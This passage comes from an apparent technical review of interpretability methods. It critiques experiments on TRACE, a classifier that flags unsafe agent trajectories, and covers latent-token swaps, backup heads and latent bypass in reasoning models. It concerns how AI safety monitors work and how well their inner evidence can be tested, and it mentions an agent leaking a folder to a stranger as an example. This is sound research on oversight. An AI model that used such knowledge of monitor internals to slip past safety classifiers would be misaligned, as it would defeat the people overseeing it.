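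Their agreement was consistent but weak. The table gives average rank correlations across the 20 texts. The comparisons with receiver heads rank sentences by their overall effect on later ones, and the other comparisons rank pairs of sentences.

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
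| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Attention from receiver heads agreed with resampling in 18 of the 20 texts, so these heads carry some information about importance. But a correlation of 0.22 means one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. An auditor who used receiver heads to choose the most important sentence would often choose the wrong one.

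There are good reasons not to expect these measures to agree closely. Resampling is noisy, and it measures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. Suppression is meant to isolate the direct effect, which may be why the two agree better for nearby sentences. It also puts the model in an off-distribution state, because later tokens cannot attend to a sentence that is still in the text. The attention measure is affected by a sentence's position. Tokens that follow a later sentence divide their attention over more text, but they are also closer to that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues checked whether position had distorted their findings and found no sign that it had, but they did not correct for it.

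Three measures gave different information about how a model solved the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four and got 20, then considered converting the number to decimal and eventually reached the right answer, 19. Resampling showed that the sentence proposing the conversion mattered most. Receiver heads highlighted sentences that began a calculation or stated a key result. Suppression showed a strong link between the sentence where the model first doubted its answer of 20 and the later one where it gave 19. A highlighted map would have shown which sentences stood out, but not the links between them.

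Suppression would work on TRACE without generating any text. Researchers could block all later positions from attending to one tool call and record the change in the unsafe probability. They would have to block attention in both the Compressor and the Reader, because otherwise the latent tokens could still carry what the Compressor had gathered from that call into the Reader. Resampling applies less directly, because a classifier writes no continuation. The nearest equivalent would be to replace steps in the trajectory.

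### The largest of many heads

Qwen3-8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in total. If a researcher examines them all and publishes the one with the most striking map, the pattern may be due in large part to the search. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured how much this kind of selection can inflate a result.

The experiment compared questions that required the model to recognise a passage's language with questions that asked whether the same passage contained a question mark. Mazaheri measured how much more attention each head gave to the passage when the language mattered. Layer 39, which seemed important for the task, had 24 heads, and three comparison layers had 72 in total.

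| What the ratio compares | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Largest head in layer 39 with the median comparison head | 4.5 |
| Median head in layer 39 with the median comparison head | 1.90 |
| Largest head in layer 39 with the largest comparison head | 1.16 |

All three ratios come from the same measurements. The first is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest of 24 numbers will exceed a typical one even if the layer is ordinary. If the increases were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the median would be about 5 and the largest of 24 about 9.6, giving a ratio of 1.9 with no difference between layers.

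To measure this effect in the real data, Mazaheri shuffled the layer labels of all 96 heads, so that "layer 39" became a random group of 24. The ratio of the largest to the median was still 3.46, and the observed 4.5 is only 1.3 times that. Mazaheri reports the ratio of the medians instead and gives no p-value for it, because a claim about one layer requires comparison with many others and the experiment measured only four layers.

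Findings about single heads can also depend on incidental choices, such as which examples are paired. In another experiment, Mazaheri replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a different example, and repeated the test with four random pairings of examples. In each pairing, between 15 and 23 of the 42 parts had a significant effect, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the parts that were significant in some pairings but not others were individual heads.

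The usual remedy is to choose a head on some examples and test it on others. It also helps to choose the head by a criterion other than the one being tested. Bogdan and colleagues chose receiver heads by how concentrated their attention was rather than by their correlation with resampling, so the search didn't directly inflate that correlation. They were less strict about how many heads to include, using 16, 32 or 64 in different analyses. If Hong and colleagues published a map of one TRACE head, readers would need to know how many heads they had looked at and whether the pattern held in trajectories they hadn't used to choose that head.

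### Backup heads

The natural way to test a promising head is to remove it, usually by setting its output to zero. But a head is often important even when removing it barely changes the output. When Bogdan and colleagues removed 128 of their model's 1,920 heads, accuracy on maths problems did not differ significantly from the original 64.1%, whether they removed the top receiver heads or random heads from the same layers. A clear difference appeared only when they removed 512 heads, with accuracy falling to 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the random ones. They suggest that long reasoning gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate.

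In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed selected attention heads from code-writing models, which raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but performance collapsed when they removed too many.

Researchers understand compensation best in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, help copy the right name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and that removing all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

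Suppose that two heads in a safety classifier can each carry information about the patient list to the readout. The unsafe probability is normally 0.95. It is 0.93 with head A removed, 0.94 with head B removed and 0.40 with both removed. The separate effects are 0.02 and 0.01, but the joint effect is 0.55. The difference,

0.55 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.52

is the interaction between the heads, and tests that remove one head at a time miss it completely. Gong and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. If a backup is completely dormant, its activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it can all be identical to those of an irrelevant head, as long as the main heads are working.

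Gong and colleagues' solution is to remove the main heads first and then see which of the others matter more than before. This ranked a known backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads one at a time from the intact model and 50% for chance. The method depended on removing the right heads first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because losing them did similar damage, the known backups no longer stood out.

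The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works differently. They turned a signal inside the model down gradually instead of deleting it, and found that the contribution of a later component r often follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal: 1 is its normal value, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The term own_r is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ_r is how strongly the component responds to the signal. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is removed. This change occurs because the component no longer counteracts the signal, although it looks like the component is compensating for the signal's loss. Ahmad and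 colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

In true-or-false tasks on four language models, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A straight line is evidence against a switch that turns on at a threshold, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

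Counterweights may not explain all of the recovery after heads are removed. In a larger version of GPT-2, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text and found that the rest of the model made up 0.97 of the lost lead. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, 0.51 from a net increase in the other components' contributions, and 0.14 from the rescaling of the final hidden state. The 0.51 is a total over many components, so it could include both counterweights and true backups.

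Removing one head can make it look less important than it was, and blocking one route into TRACE's readout can do the same for that route. If the verdict stayed the same when the readout could no longer attend to the patient list, the information might have come through the words of the later email call, which had already attended to the list, or through the latent tokens. Researchers could repeat the test with those routes blocked too, but each added block moves the model further off-distribution. They would therefore need to show that blocking the same number of connections elsewhere leaves the verdict unchanged.

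## Swapping and shuffling the latent tokens of a safety classifier

If a verdict survives when the readout can no longer attend to a risky passage, the evidence may have come through the latent tokens. Hong and colleagues tested that route in TRACE by altering only the 16 latent tokens that the Compressor passes to the Reader, leaving the trajectory's text unchanged. TRACE became clearly less accurate, whereas similar replacements made little difference to the answers of the vision-language models in *Cosine Misleads* (2026) and *Beyond Visual Memory*. The drop in TRACE's accuracy is better support than the attention map for the claim that evidence reaches the verdict through the latent tokens.

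### The two interventions

A latent swap gives the Reader the words of one trajectory (the recipient) with the latent tokens of another (the donor). The Reader's input changes from [E; W(S)] to [E; W(S′)], where S holds the recipient's latent tokens and S′ the donor's. Hong and colleagues drew each donor at random from trajectories in the same test set that had the same correct label as the recipient, safe or unsafe, and a length within 20% of the recipient's. The donor's latent tokens are real Compressor outputs rather than arbitrary vectors.

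A token shuffle keeps the recipient's own latent tokens but puts them in a random order, so most of the vectors end up in a different slot.

Hong and colleagues applied both interventions to the Qwen3-8B version of TRACE on the Pre-Ex-Bench test set. They repeated each one five times per trajectory with new random draws and averaged the results. The table gives the scores as percentages. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the classifier flags.

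| Latent tokens | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, in the usual order | 92.06 ± 2.26 | 89.69 ± 1.63 | 89.27 ± 1.92 |
| Another trajectory's (swap) | 82.48 ± 3.14 | 77.75 ± 2.47 | 76.18 ± 2.84 |
| Own, reordered (shuffle) | 86.31 ± 2.85 | 82.54 ± 2.19 | 81.42 ± 2.51 |

Hong and colleagues argue that the latent tokens are a reference specific to the trajectory. Their appendix also states that they would count the outcome as support for this account if both interventions lowered all three scores and the swap lowered them at least as much as the shuffle. Small, equal drops would have suggested that the latent tokens only add general salience, and they would then have weakened their claim. The results met the condition for support, with the swap lowering accuracy by 9.6 points and recall by 13.1, and the shuffle lowering them by 5.8 and 7.9.

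The size of these drops depends on how well a classifier could do without looking at the trajectory at all. That follows from the share of unsafe cases, u, which the three scores determine:

u = (1 − A) / (2R(1/F − 1))

Here A is accuracy, R is unsafe recall and F is F1, all as fractions. The unaltered row gives an unsafe share of 0.0794 / 0.2052, or 0.39, and the other two rows give 0.40. A classifier that always answered "safe" would therefore score about 60%. Qwen2.5-3B, a weaker model in the same paper, came close to this after full fine-tuning. It flagged only 3.77% of the unsafe trajectories in Pre-Ex-Bench and had an accuracy of 58.59%. The swap removed about 30% of TRACE's advantage over the 60% baseline, and the shuffle removed about 18%.

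The same arithmetic separates the two kinds of error. The next table shows them per 100 trajectories, assuming 40 are unsafe.

| Latent tokens | Unsafe trajectories missed | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Own, in the usual order | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Swap | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Shuffle | 7.4 | 6.3 |

Both kinds of error roughly doubled under the swap, so the wrong latent tokens did not simply make TRACE more lenient or more suspicious. This result helps determine what the latent tokens carry.

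### Five explanations and what they predict

Hong and colleagues compare their account with one alternative, in which the Reader treats the latent tokens as a "passive bag of high-density tokens", but there are at least five possibilities.

| Explanation | Recall after a same-label swap | Recall after a shuffle | Fits the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Reader ignores the latent tokens | About 89 | About 89 | No |
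| They make alarming words stand out, in the same way for every trajectory | About 89 | About 89, or lower if order matters | No |
| They carry only a verdict | About 89 | About 89, or lower if order matters | No |
| They carry evidence specific to this trajectory | Lower | Lower if order matters | Yes |
| The Reader fails when the latent tokens and the words don't match | Lower | Lower if a new order counts as a mismatch | Yes |

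The swap counts against general salience because another trajectory's latent tokens would provide the same general signal. The prediction for a pure verdict code is less obvious. Suppose the Compressor does all the judging, writes "safe" or "unsafe" into the latent tokens, and the Reader repeats it. TRACE catches 89.27% of unsafe trajectories, so 89.27% of unsafe donors carry the code for "unsafe". A trajectory that TRACE normally catches has a 10.73% chance of drawing a donor with the wrong code, which costs

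0.8927 × 0.1073 = 0.096

or 9.6 points of recall. But a trajectory that TRACE normally misses has an 89.27% chance of drawing a donor with the right code, and this gains the same 9.6 points. Recall should stay near 89, and it fell to 76. Matching donors by length could shift the prediction a little if TRACE's misses cluster at certain lengths, but probably not by 13 points.

The Reader might also reach its own verdict from the words and combine it with the verdict in the code. If it answered "unsafe" only when both verdicts were unsafe, the swap would lower recall to about 80%, but false alarms would almost disappear, because a safe trajectory and its safe donor would both have to be misjudged. If it answered "unsafe" when either verdict was unsafe, false alarms would rise and misses would fall, so neither rule would make both kinds of error more common.

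A Reader that adds up graded evidence should improve when its latent tokens are swapped for those of another trajectory with the same label, but TRACE got worse. Suppose that for unsafe trajectories the words and the latent tokens each contribute a normally distributed score with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the verdict is "unsafe" when the sum is above 0. Scores from the same trajectory will tend to have correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.8, recall is 85%. If the latent tokens come from a different unsafe trajectory, the correlation drops to 0 and recall rises to 92%.

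The latent tokens may well contain a verdict, but something else about them must also matter. They may carry evidence specific to the trajectory, or the classifier may fail when the tokens are paired with a different trajectory. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

To see how a mismatch alone could cause the drop, suppose the Reader's score is

v + t(latent tokens) − t(words)

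where v is a verdict code in the latent tokens and t reflects the topic, such as medicine or finance. The topic says nothing about safety. In training, the latent tokens always come from the same trajectory as the words, so the two topic terms cancel and nothing discourages the model from including them. Take an unsafe trajectory with v = 2 and t = 3. Its score is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, which is unsafe. Now swap in latent tokens from another unsafe trajectory with v = 2 and t = 0. The score becomes 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, and the verdict changes to safe. The only useful content was the verdict code, yet the swap did harm, and for other pairs of topics it would cause false alarms instead.

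The swap gives the Reader an off-distribution input, even though each set of latent tokens is ordinary on its own. Hong and colleagues are right that the swap preserves the overall distribution of latent vectors, but it changes the distribution of the pairs that the Reader receives.

Edited copies of a trajectory would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could take an unsafe trajectory that TRACE classifies correctly and change its names, dates and products while keeping every event that bears on safety. They would then give the Reader the original words with the copy's latent tokens. If the latent tokens matter because they carry evidence about what happened, the verdict should usually stay correct. If it was wrong nearly as often as with latent tokens from an unrelated trajectory, a mismatch between the words and the latent tokens would be the better explanation.

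### Donors with the same label and donors with the opposite one

Hong and colleagues matched each recipient with a donor that had the same correct label, so that nobody could attribute a changed verdict to a donor with a different answer. But this matching may give away the right answer, because the classifier is supposed to work out that label itself. Any general sign of danger in an unsafe donor's latent tokens pushes the classifier towards the correct verdict on an unsafe recipient.

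The 9.6-point drop is more impressive because the leak helped TRACE. The leak also means that 82.48% probably overestimates how well the Reader can do without information from the right trajectory. Choosing donors without regard to label would give a fairer estimate.

Swapping in latent tokens from donors with the opposite label would show how much of the tokens' effect is a verdict that carries over from one trajectory to another. If the tokens encoded only a verdict, unsafe trajectories would receive the verdicts of safe donors, of which TRACE flags only about 6%. Recall would then fall from 89% to about 6%, and accuracy from 92% to about 9%. If the tokens carried no transferable verdict, opposite-label donors would lower performance about as much as same-label donors. Hong and colleagues did not run this test, so the size of the transferable part is unknown.

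Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) used both kinds of donor in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their classifier, LR-GUARD, judges single prompts, not agent trajectories. It adds 32 latent tokens after the prompt before writing its label. Training aligns 8 of these tokens with an argument that the prompt is safe, 8 with an argument that it is unsafe, and 16 with a comparison of the two. The arguments come from a teacher model's written reasoning.

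For each test prompt, Islam and colleagues replaced the hidden states at all 32 positions with those from another prompt in the same test set. They did this at the input of every layer, so the replaced positions could not pick up anything from the original prompt. They matched donor prompts closely by length and used only prompts that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. Then they measured how much the probability of the correct label changed. They repeated the experiment for models trained on three datasets, each with three random seeds and three test sets.

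On average, same-label replacements raised confidence in the correct label, and opposite-label replacements generally lowered it. Islam and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens contain information relevant to the decision and influence it. The opposite-label result supports this well, because the answer moved towards the donor's label.

The same-label result depends a good deal on the choice of donors. Suppose LR-GUARD gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for 90 prompts out of 100 and 0.20 for the other 10, an average of 0.875. All the donors come from the correctly classified group, so if every recipient took on its donor's verdict, the average would rise to 0.95. Confidence rises because the swap replaces latent tokens from a mix of correctly and incorrectly classified prompts with tokens from correctly classified prompts only. This rise would be expected even if the latent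 tokens encoded only the verdict, so it does not show that they hold anything specific to the prompt.

The same selection would have made the TRACE experiment a sharper test. If the latent tokens encoded only the verdict, using correctly classified donors would give a recall of 100%, so even an unchanged recall of 89% would have been evidence against that hypothesis. Hong and colleagues allowed misclassified donors, which is closer to normal use but leaves some doubt about how much they contributed to the drop.

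The two classifiers appear to differ, since latent tokens from another prompt with the same label help LR-GUARD but harm TRACE. The LR-GUARD result also slightly weakens the mismatch explanation for TRACE, because it shows that mismatched pairs don't always break a safety classifier. But the designs are too different for this comparison to settle the matter. LR-GUARD writes its label at later positions, which the experiment doesn't change, whereas the swap in TRACE probably replaces the vector at the readout position.

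The latent tokens might also encode a type of risk, such as a privacy leak, which is more than a bare verdict but less than evidence about particular steps. The Reader might then check that type against the words. Random unsafe donors would often have the wrong type, which could explain the drop. Pre-Ex-Bench labels each risky trajectory by type, so Hong and colleagues could match donors on type as well. If the drop then disappeared, the latent tokens would carry little beyond the type of risk.

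### Order and the readout slot

Hong and colleagues intend the shuffle to destroy only the order of the latent tokens. However, the last latent token appears to double as the readout, so a shuffle nearly always changes the readout vector too. The readout then starts from a vector that training never put in that slot, which might explain the whole drop. They could check this by shuffling only the first 15 latent tokens.

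The swap has the same complication because it always replaces the readout vector. If that vector already summarised the Compressor's findings, changing it alone could cause most of the damage, and the other 15 latent tokens might matter little. Swapping only the last latent token, and then only the first 15, would show how much each part contributes.

Order could also matter because each slot always comes from the same learned query token, so the slots can specialise. Hong and colleagues suggest that different query tokens collect evidence from different parts of a trajectory when that evidence is compositional, and that sparse evidence occupies a few slots while the rest stay dormant. A shuffle would disturb this arrangement, but it moves all the slots at once, so it can't show which ones the verdict depends on, whereas replacing one slot at a time could.

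Shuffling also changes what each latent token can attend to, because the Reader's causal mask limits it to the words and the latent tokens before it. A vector moved from slot 12 to slot 2 has ten fewer latent tokens before it, and the positional encodings also change how strongly it attends to the words. The shuffled vectors enter the Reader unchanged but differ from the originals after the first layer.

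A swap changes the content of the latent tokens but keeps their order, since each donor token arrives in its usual slot, while a shuffle changes only the order. Hong and colleagues instead assume that a swap breaks both, and they base on this their condition that a swap should do at least as much harm as a shuffle. If the slots had strict roles, a shuffle could easily have been worse. The swap's larger effect is therefore modest evidence that content matters more than arrangement, but it doesn't confirm a prediction that the trajectory-specific account had to make.

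Wang and colleagues' experiment on DRAFT, the earlier classifier with a similar design, is also relevant to the readout slot. They trained versions with the latent tokens at different places in the sequence. Accuracy was highest with the tokens near the end and much lower with them at the start. Wang and colleagues attribute this to recency, since nearby vectors may be easier for a readout at the end to use. But in a design that reads the verdict from the final position, putting the latent tokens at the end also makes one of them the readout, so the result fits either explanation.

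### How firm the differences are

The accuracy intervals for the swap (79.3 to 85.6) and the shuffle (83.5 to 89.2) overlap, though overlap doesn't prove that two results are equal. A rough calculation that treats the results as independent gives the 3.8-point difference a margin of √(3.14² + 2.85²), or 4.2 points, so it could be zero. For recall, the difference is 5.2 points with a margin of 3.8, which excludes zero. Hong and colleagues altered the same trajectories in both conditions, so a trajectory-by-trajectory comparison would be more precise than either calculation, but they don't report one.

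A larger problem is that the margins in the first, unaltered row probably show variation between training runs, while those in the other two rows are supposed to show variation between test trajectories. Hong and colleagues describe the margins as 95% bootstrap intervals, which measure how much the score varies when the test trajectories are resampled 1,000 times. But they took the unaltered row from their main results, where the ± is a standard deviation over training runs with different random seeds. The DRAFT paper also reports that row's F1, 89.69 ± 1.63, as a mean and standard deviation over seeds.

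The interval for recall is also narrower than the one for accuracy in all three rows. It should normally be wider, because recall depends only on the unsafe trajectories, which are about 40% of the total.

The weaker models give a rough idea of what the margins ought to be. An accuracy of 58.59% with 3.77% of unsafe cases caught fits a test set of 256 trajectories, 106 of them unsafe, since 150/256 is 58.59% and 4/106 is 3.77%. For a proportion p measured on n trajectories, the usual 95% margin is

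1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the swap experiment used the same test set, the unaltered classifier's margin would be about 3.3 points for accuracy and 5.9 for recall, compared with the 2.26 and 1.92 in the table. The next table applies the formula to the drops. This calculation is conservative because it ignores the precision gained by averaging five draws and using the same trajectories throughout.

| Intervention | Drop in accuracy | Drop in recall |
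|---|---|---|
| Swap | 9.6 ± 5.7 | 13.1 ± 10.0 |
| Shuffle | 5.8 ± 5.4 | 7.9 ± 9.5 |

The swap's effects on accuracy and recall both hold up under this stricter analysis. The shuffle's effect on accuracy barely holds up, and its effect on recall does not. The swap finding is better supported than the shuffle finding, and it is also more informative.

A new baseline is also needed because the 92.06% reported for the unaltered classifier probably doesn't come from a single run. On 256 trajectories, one run could score 91.80% or 92.19%, but nothing in between. Unless the main experiment used a different test set, the figure is probably an average over several trained versions of TRACE. Hong and colleagues say that they altered one checkpoint. If training runs vary by a standard deviation of 2.26 points, that checkpoint could easily have scored 90% or 94% before they altered it, and the true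 drop would be about 2 points smaller or larger. Running the unaltered checkpoint on the same trajectories would remove this doubt and would take very little work.

Reporting the five repeats separately would also help. An average recall of 76% could mean that TRACE catches the same 76% of unsafe trajectories with every donor, or that most unsafe trajectories are caught with some donors and missed with others. If the verdict varied with the donor, researchers could check what the donors that led to misses had in common, such as a different topic or a wrong verdict of their own.

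### The ablations and the figures shared with DRAFT

TRACE's ablations test the latent tokens more crudely. In one, Hong and colleagues replaced the learned query tokens with random ones. Accuracy dropped by about 21 points to 70.82% on ASSEBench and by about 10 points to 81.94% on Pre-Ex-Bench. The number of added positions stayed the same, so they conclude that TRACE's gains come from learned compression and not from extra tokens. That conclusion is reasonable, at least for accuracy. On Pre-Ex-Bench, using another trajectory's latent tokens lowered accuracy almost as much as the random query tokens did, to 82.48%.

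Hong and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the classifier with the random query tokens, and the interpretation of the drop depends on this. If they did, the drop measures the value of learning the query tokens. If they instead inserted random vectors into a trained classifier, the Compressor received inputs unlike any in training, so a large drop would be unsurprising.

Another ablation removed the latent tokens, and accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.40% to 47.93%. About half of R-Judge is unsafe, so this is no better than guessing. A classifier that had only lost a helpful reference should still get something from the words, especially as R-Judge's records are short, so chance accuracy suggests that the classifier had stopped working. Removing the latent tokens probably also removes the position where the verdict is read out. The vector w would then be applied to the hidden state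 of an ordinary word, and without retraining there is no reason to expect that to work. The drop could therefore come from disconnecting the output and have nothing to do with attention.

Several of the ablation figures also appear in the DRAFT paper (April 2026), which shares five authors with TRACE, but the two papers report these figures for different experiments. DRAFT's Extractor corresponds to TRACE's Compressor, and its Reasoner corresponds to TRACE's Reader.

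| Figure (accuracy) | In TRACE | In DRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| 70.82 | Random query tokens | Reasoner removed |
| 47.93, on R-Judge | Latent tokens removed | Ordinary LoRA training without latent tokens |
| 81.06, 88.86 and 83.01, on ASSEBench with three smaller backbones | MAGE, the baseline with a written memory | Extractor alone |

In the last row, every score the papers give for those backbones matches, including accuracy, F1, precision and recall on three benchmarks. The full systems also have the same headline results, running time and memory use. Shared code, reused runs or a renamed variant might explain some of this. The overlap matters here because an ablation is only informative if readers know what the researchers removed.

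The figure of 70.82% is especially hard to explain. When Wang and colleagues remove the Reasoner, they lose the adapter that trains the second network, leaving a trained first network in front of an unadapted second one. That sounds very much like the complete TRACE design, for which TRACE reports 91.57% on ASSEBench. The difference might come from the readout, since TRACE trains the vector w, while Wang and colleagues write that the Extractor alone "lacks a stable decision readout". But in their additional results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Extractor alone reached 90.81% on ASSEBench, higher than the full system's 89.69%.

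The ablations deserve little weight as evidence about TRACE's latent tokens until someone repeats them. The DRAFT paper has no counterpart to the swap and shuffle, so this problem doesn't affect their results, but it does affect their baseline. In DRAFT, training also adapted the second network. If the 92.06% came from there, the first table would compare two different classifiers, and part of the drop would not be due to swapping.

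### The choice of benchmark and the role of the words

Hong and colleagues ran the swap and shuffle on one benchmark with one backbone, and they warn that the pattern may differ elsewhere. Pre-Ex-Bench is also a less demanding test of their account than LongSafety. Its trajectories are shorter, and full fine-tuning does almost as well as TRACE on it, so a model can do well there without a separate summary of the trajectory. The latent tokens should matter most for delayed and compositional evidence, and running the swap on each group of the sorted LongSafety trajectories would test this directly. A larger drop for compositional cases than for sparse ones would fit their account well, since there is no obvious reason why a drop caused by mismatch would follow those categories.

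Better donors or a larger test set would not make the swap identify the relevant words, because every word stays the same in all three conditions. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment tests only whether the Reader depends on latent tokens from the right trajectory. For example, an agent might get permission to read a folder and later send its contents to a stranger. If TRACE flags the trajectory with its own latent tokens but not with a donor's, the missing information might have concerned the permission, the stranger's address, the link between them, or an incidental feature common in unsafe training examples.

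## The same replacement tests in models that reason with latent tokens

Other researchers have tried a wider range of replacements than Hong and colleagues did, on models that use latent tokens to reason about images, arithmetic and logic. In many of these models, accuracy hardly changes when all the original content of the latent tokens is replaced. One study also measured attention to the latent tokens before and after replacing them, which makes it possible to check whether attention to the tokens indicates that the model depends on them.

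### Reasoning steps as vectors

A language model that reasons in words normally converts its final hidden state into a word, then takes that word as its next input. A latent reasoning model sometimes skips the conversion and takes the hidden state itself as the next input. It does this for a fixed number of steps, often between five and twelve, and then returns to words. It computes its latent tokens one after another, whereas TRACE's Compressor produces all 16 of its latent tokens in a single pass.

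Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four families of vision-language models that reason this way: LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR. Their training data pairs each question with an intermediate image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture. An encoder or teacher network turns this image into vectors called oracle latents. The training loss has two parts:

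−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier text, z, x) + γ (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(ẑₖ, z*ₖ)

Here x is the picture and question, z is the latent tokens and y is the correct text, T tokens long. The first term falls as the correct text becomes more likely. The second falls as the K latent tokens that the model generates (ẑ) get closer to the oracle latents (z*), where ℓ measures the distance and γ weights this term. After this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), some of the models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), which drops the second term.

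This loss does not force the answer to depend on the latent tokens. A model could learn to imitate the crop and still take everything it needs for the answer from the picture.

### Four ways to replace the latent tokens

Viveiros and colleagues let each model answer normally, then repeated the test with one of four replacements:

- **Unrelated crop:** latent tokens computed from part of another question's picture.
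- **Noise:** random numbers.
- **Zeros:** vectors with every entry set to zero.
- **Skipping:** the marker that ends the latent steps, placed directly after the one that starts them.

The unrelated crop gives the model a familiar kind of vector that has nothing to do with the question. The other three replacements are off-distribution inputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent on VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the four families.

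| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn SFT | LanteRn RL | Monet SFT | Monet RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Unrelated crop | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| Oracle | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

Most replacements changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction. The exception is Monet SFT, which fell to 41% when zeros replaced its latent tokens. But it scored 78% with no latent tokens, so losing their content can't explain the fall.

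Viveiros and colleagues argue that if a model keeps its accuracy under even one uninformative replacement, it didn't need its own latent tokens to reach that accuracy. They would have counted a model as reliant on its latent tokens only if it did significantly better with them than with every replacement. None of the 18 combinations of six models and three benchmarks met this standard. On VisCoT, ILVR did significantly worse with zeros (by 2.9 points) and with skipping (by 2.2 points), but slightly better with the unrelated crop.

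The result is most reliable on VisCoT, where the test used 3,000 questions. The other two benchmarks, BLINK and V\*, had 265 and 191, so an accuracy score on either one has a margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing the same questions under each condition is more precise, but could still miss a small benefit.

The models might have made little use of their latent tokens only because they generated poor ones. The last row of the table gives the results when the oracle latents were supplied instead. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points. That gain was in LVR, which did just as well with the latent tokens skipped. Viveiros and colleagues call this a latent bypass, because the models answer from the picture and question and make little use of the latent tokens.

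### More attention to empty vectors

For three of the models, Viveiros and colleagues also measured the share of later reasoning tokens' attention that went to the latent positions, averaged over heads and layers. The table gives these shares and the models' accuracy on VisCoT, all in per cent.

| Model | Attention to own latents | Attention to zeros | Accuracy with own latents | Accuracy with zeros |
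|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn SFT | 0.46 | 2.23 | 78 | 79 |
| LVR | 4.02 | 5.20 | 73 | 76 |
| Monet RL | 1.92 | 7.08 | 83 | 85 |

In LanteRn SFT, zeroed latent tokens drew almost five times as much attention as the ones the model generated itself. In the first quarter of the layers, zeroing the tokens raised their share of attention from 0.05% to 4.34%. Accuracy was practically the same with the zeroed tokens, with the model's own, and when the model skipped latent tokens, so the extra attention is not evidence that LanteRn relied more on the zeroed ones.

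Viveiros and colleagues don't explain the increase. The zeroed positions may act as attention sinks. But in later layers they can collect information from the picture and the question, so some of the attention they receive may retrieve that information. Still, LanteRn SFT scored 79% when it skipped the latent tokens, even though skipping them also loses this information.

Attention was also a poor indicator of whether the latent tokens had the right content. Oracle latents received 3.97% of the attention in LVR and 1.79% in Monet RL, close to the shares for the models' own latent tokens. So if Hong and colleagues reported that half of the attention in TRACE's readout went to the latent tokens, that figure would help readers interpret their map, but it wouldn't show that the verdict depended on those tokens.

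### Controls in which the latent tokens matter

A test that finds no reliance is convincing only if it can detect reliance where it exists. Viveiros and colleagues checked this by retraining LanteRn on pictures with the relevant region masked. The intermediate image still showed that region, so only the oracle latents contained the masked content. They also trained a comparison model with placeholder tokens instead of latent tokens.

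| Latent tokens | Accuracy, original pictures (%) | Accuracy, masked pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79 | 75 |
| Unrelated crop | 78 | 61 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |
| Placeholders (separate model) | 79 | 59 |

With masked pictures, the replacements lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points, to about the level of the model that never had latent tokens. This suggests that the model lost only the information in the oracle latents. If the replacements had disrupted it in some other way, accuracy should have fallen below 59%. With the original pictures, the placeholder model did as well as the one with oracle latents. This helps explain the bypass, since the crop added nothing useful that the model couldn't find in the full picture.

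The second control used puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. The model had to work out the rotation between two shapes, apply it to a third and choose the result from four options. Accuracy was 86% with oracle latents and between 25% and 30% with replacements, where guessing would give 25%. The effect is strong, but it was also easy to detect. In the sample that Viveiros and colleagues print, the intermediate image appears to be the third shape already rotated by the right angle, so the oracle latents nearly give away the answer. The controls therefore show that replacement can detect heavy reliance on latent tokens, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect when a model takes only a small hint from them.

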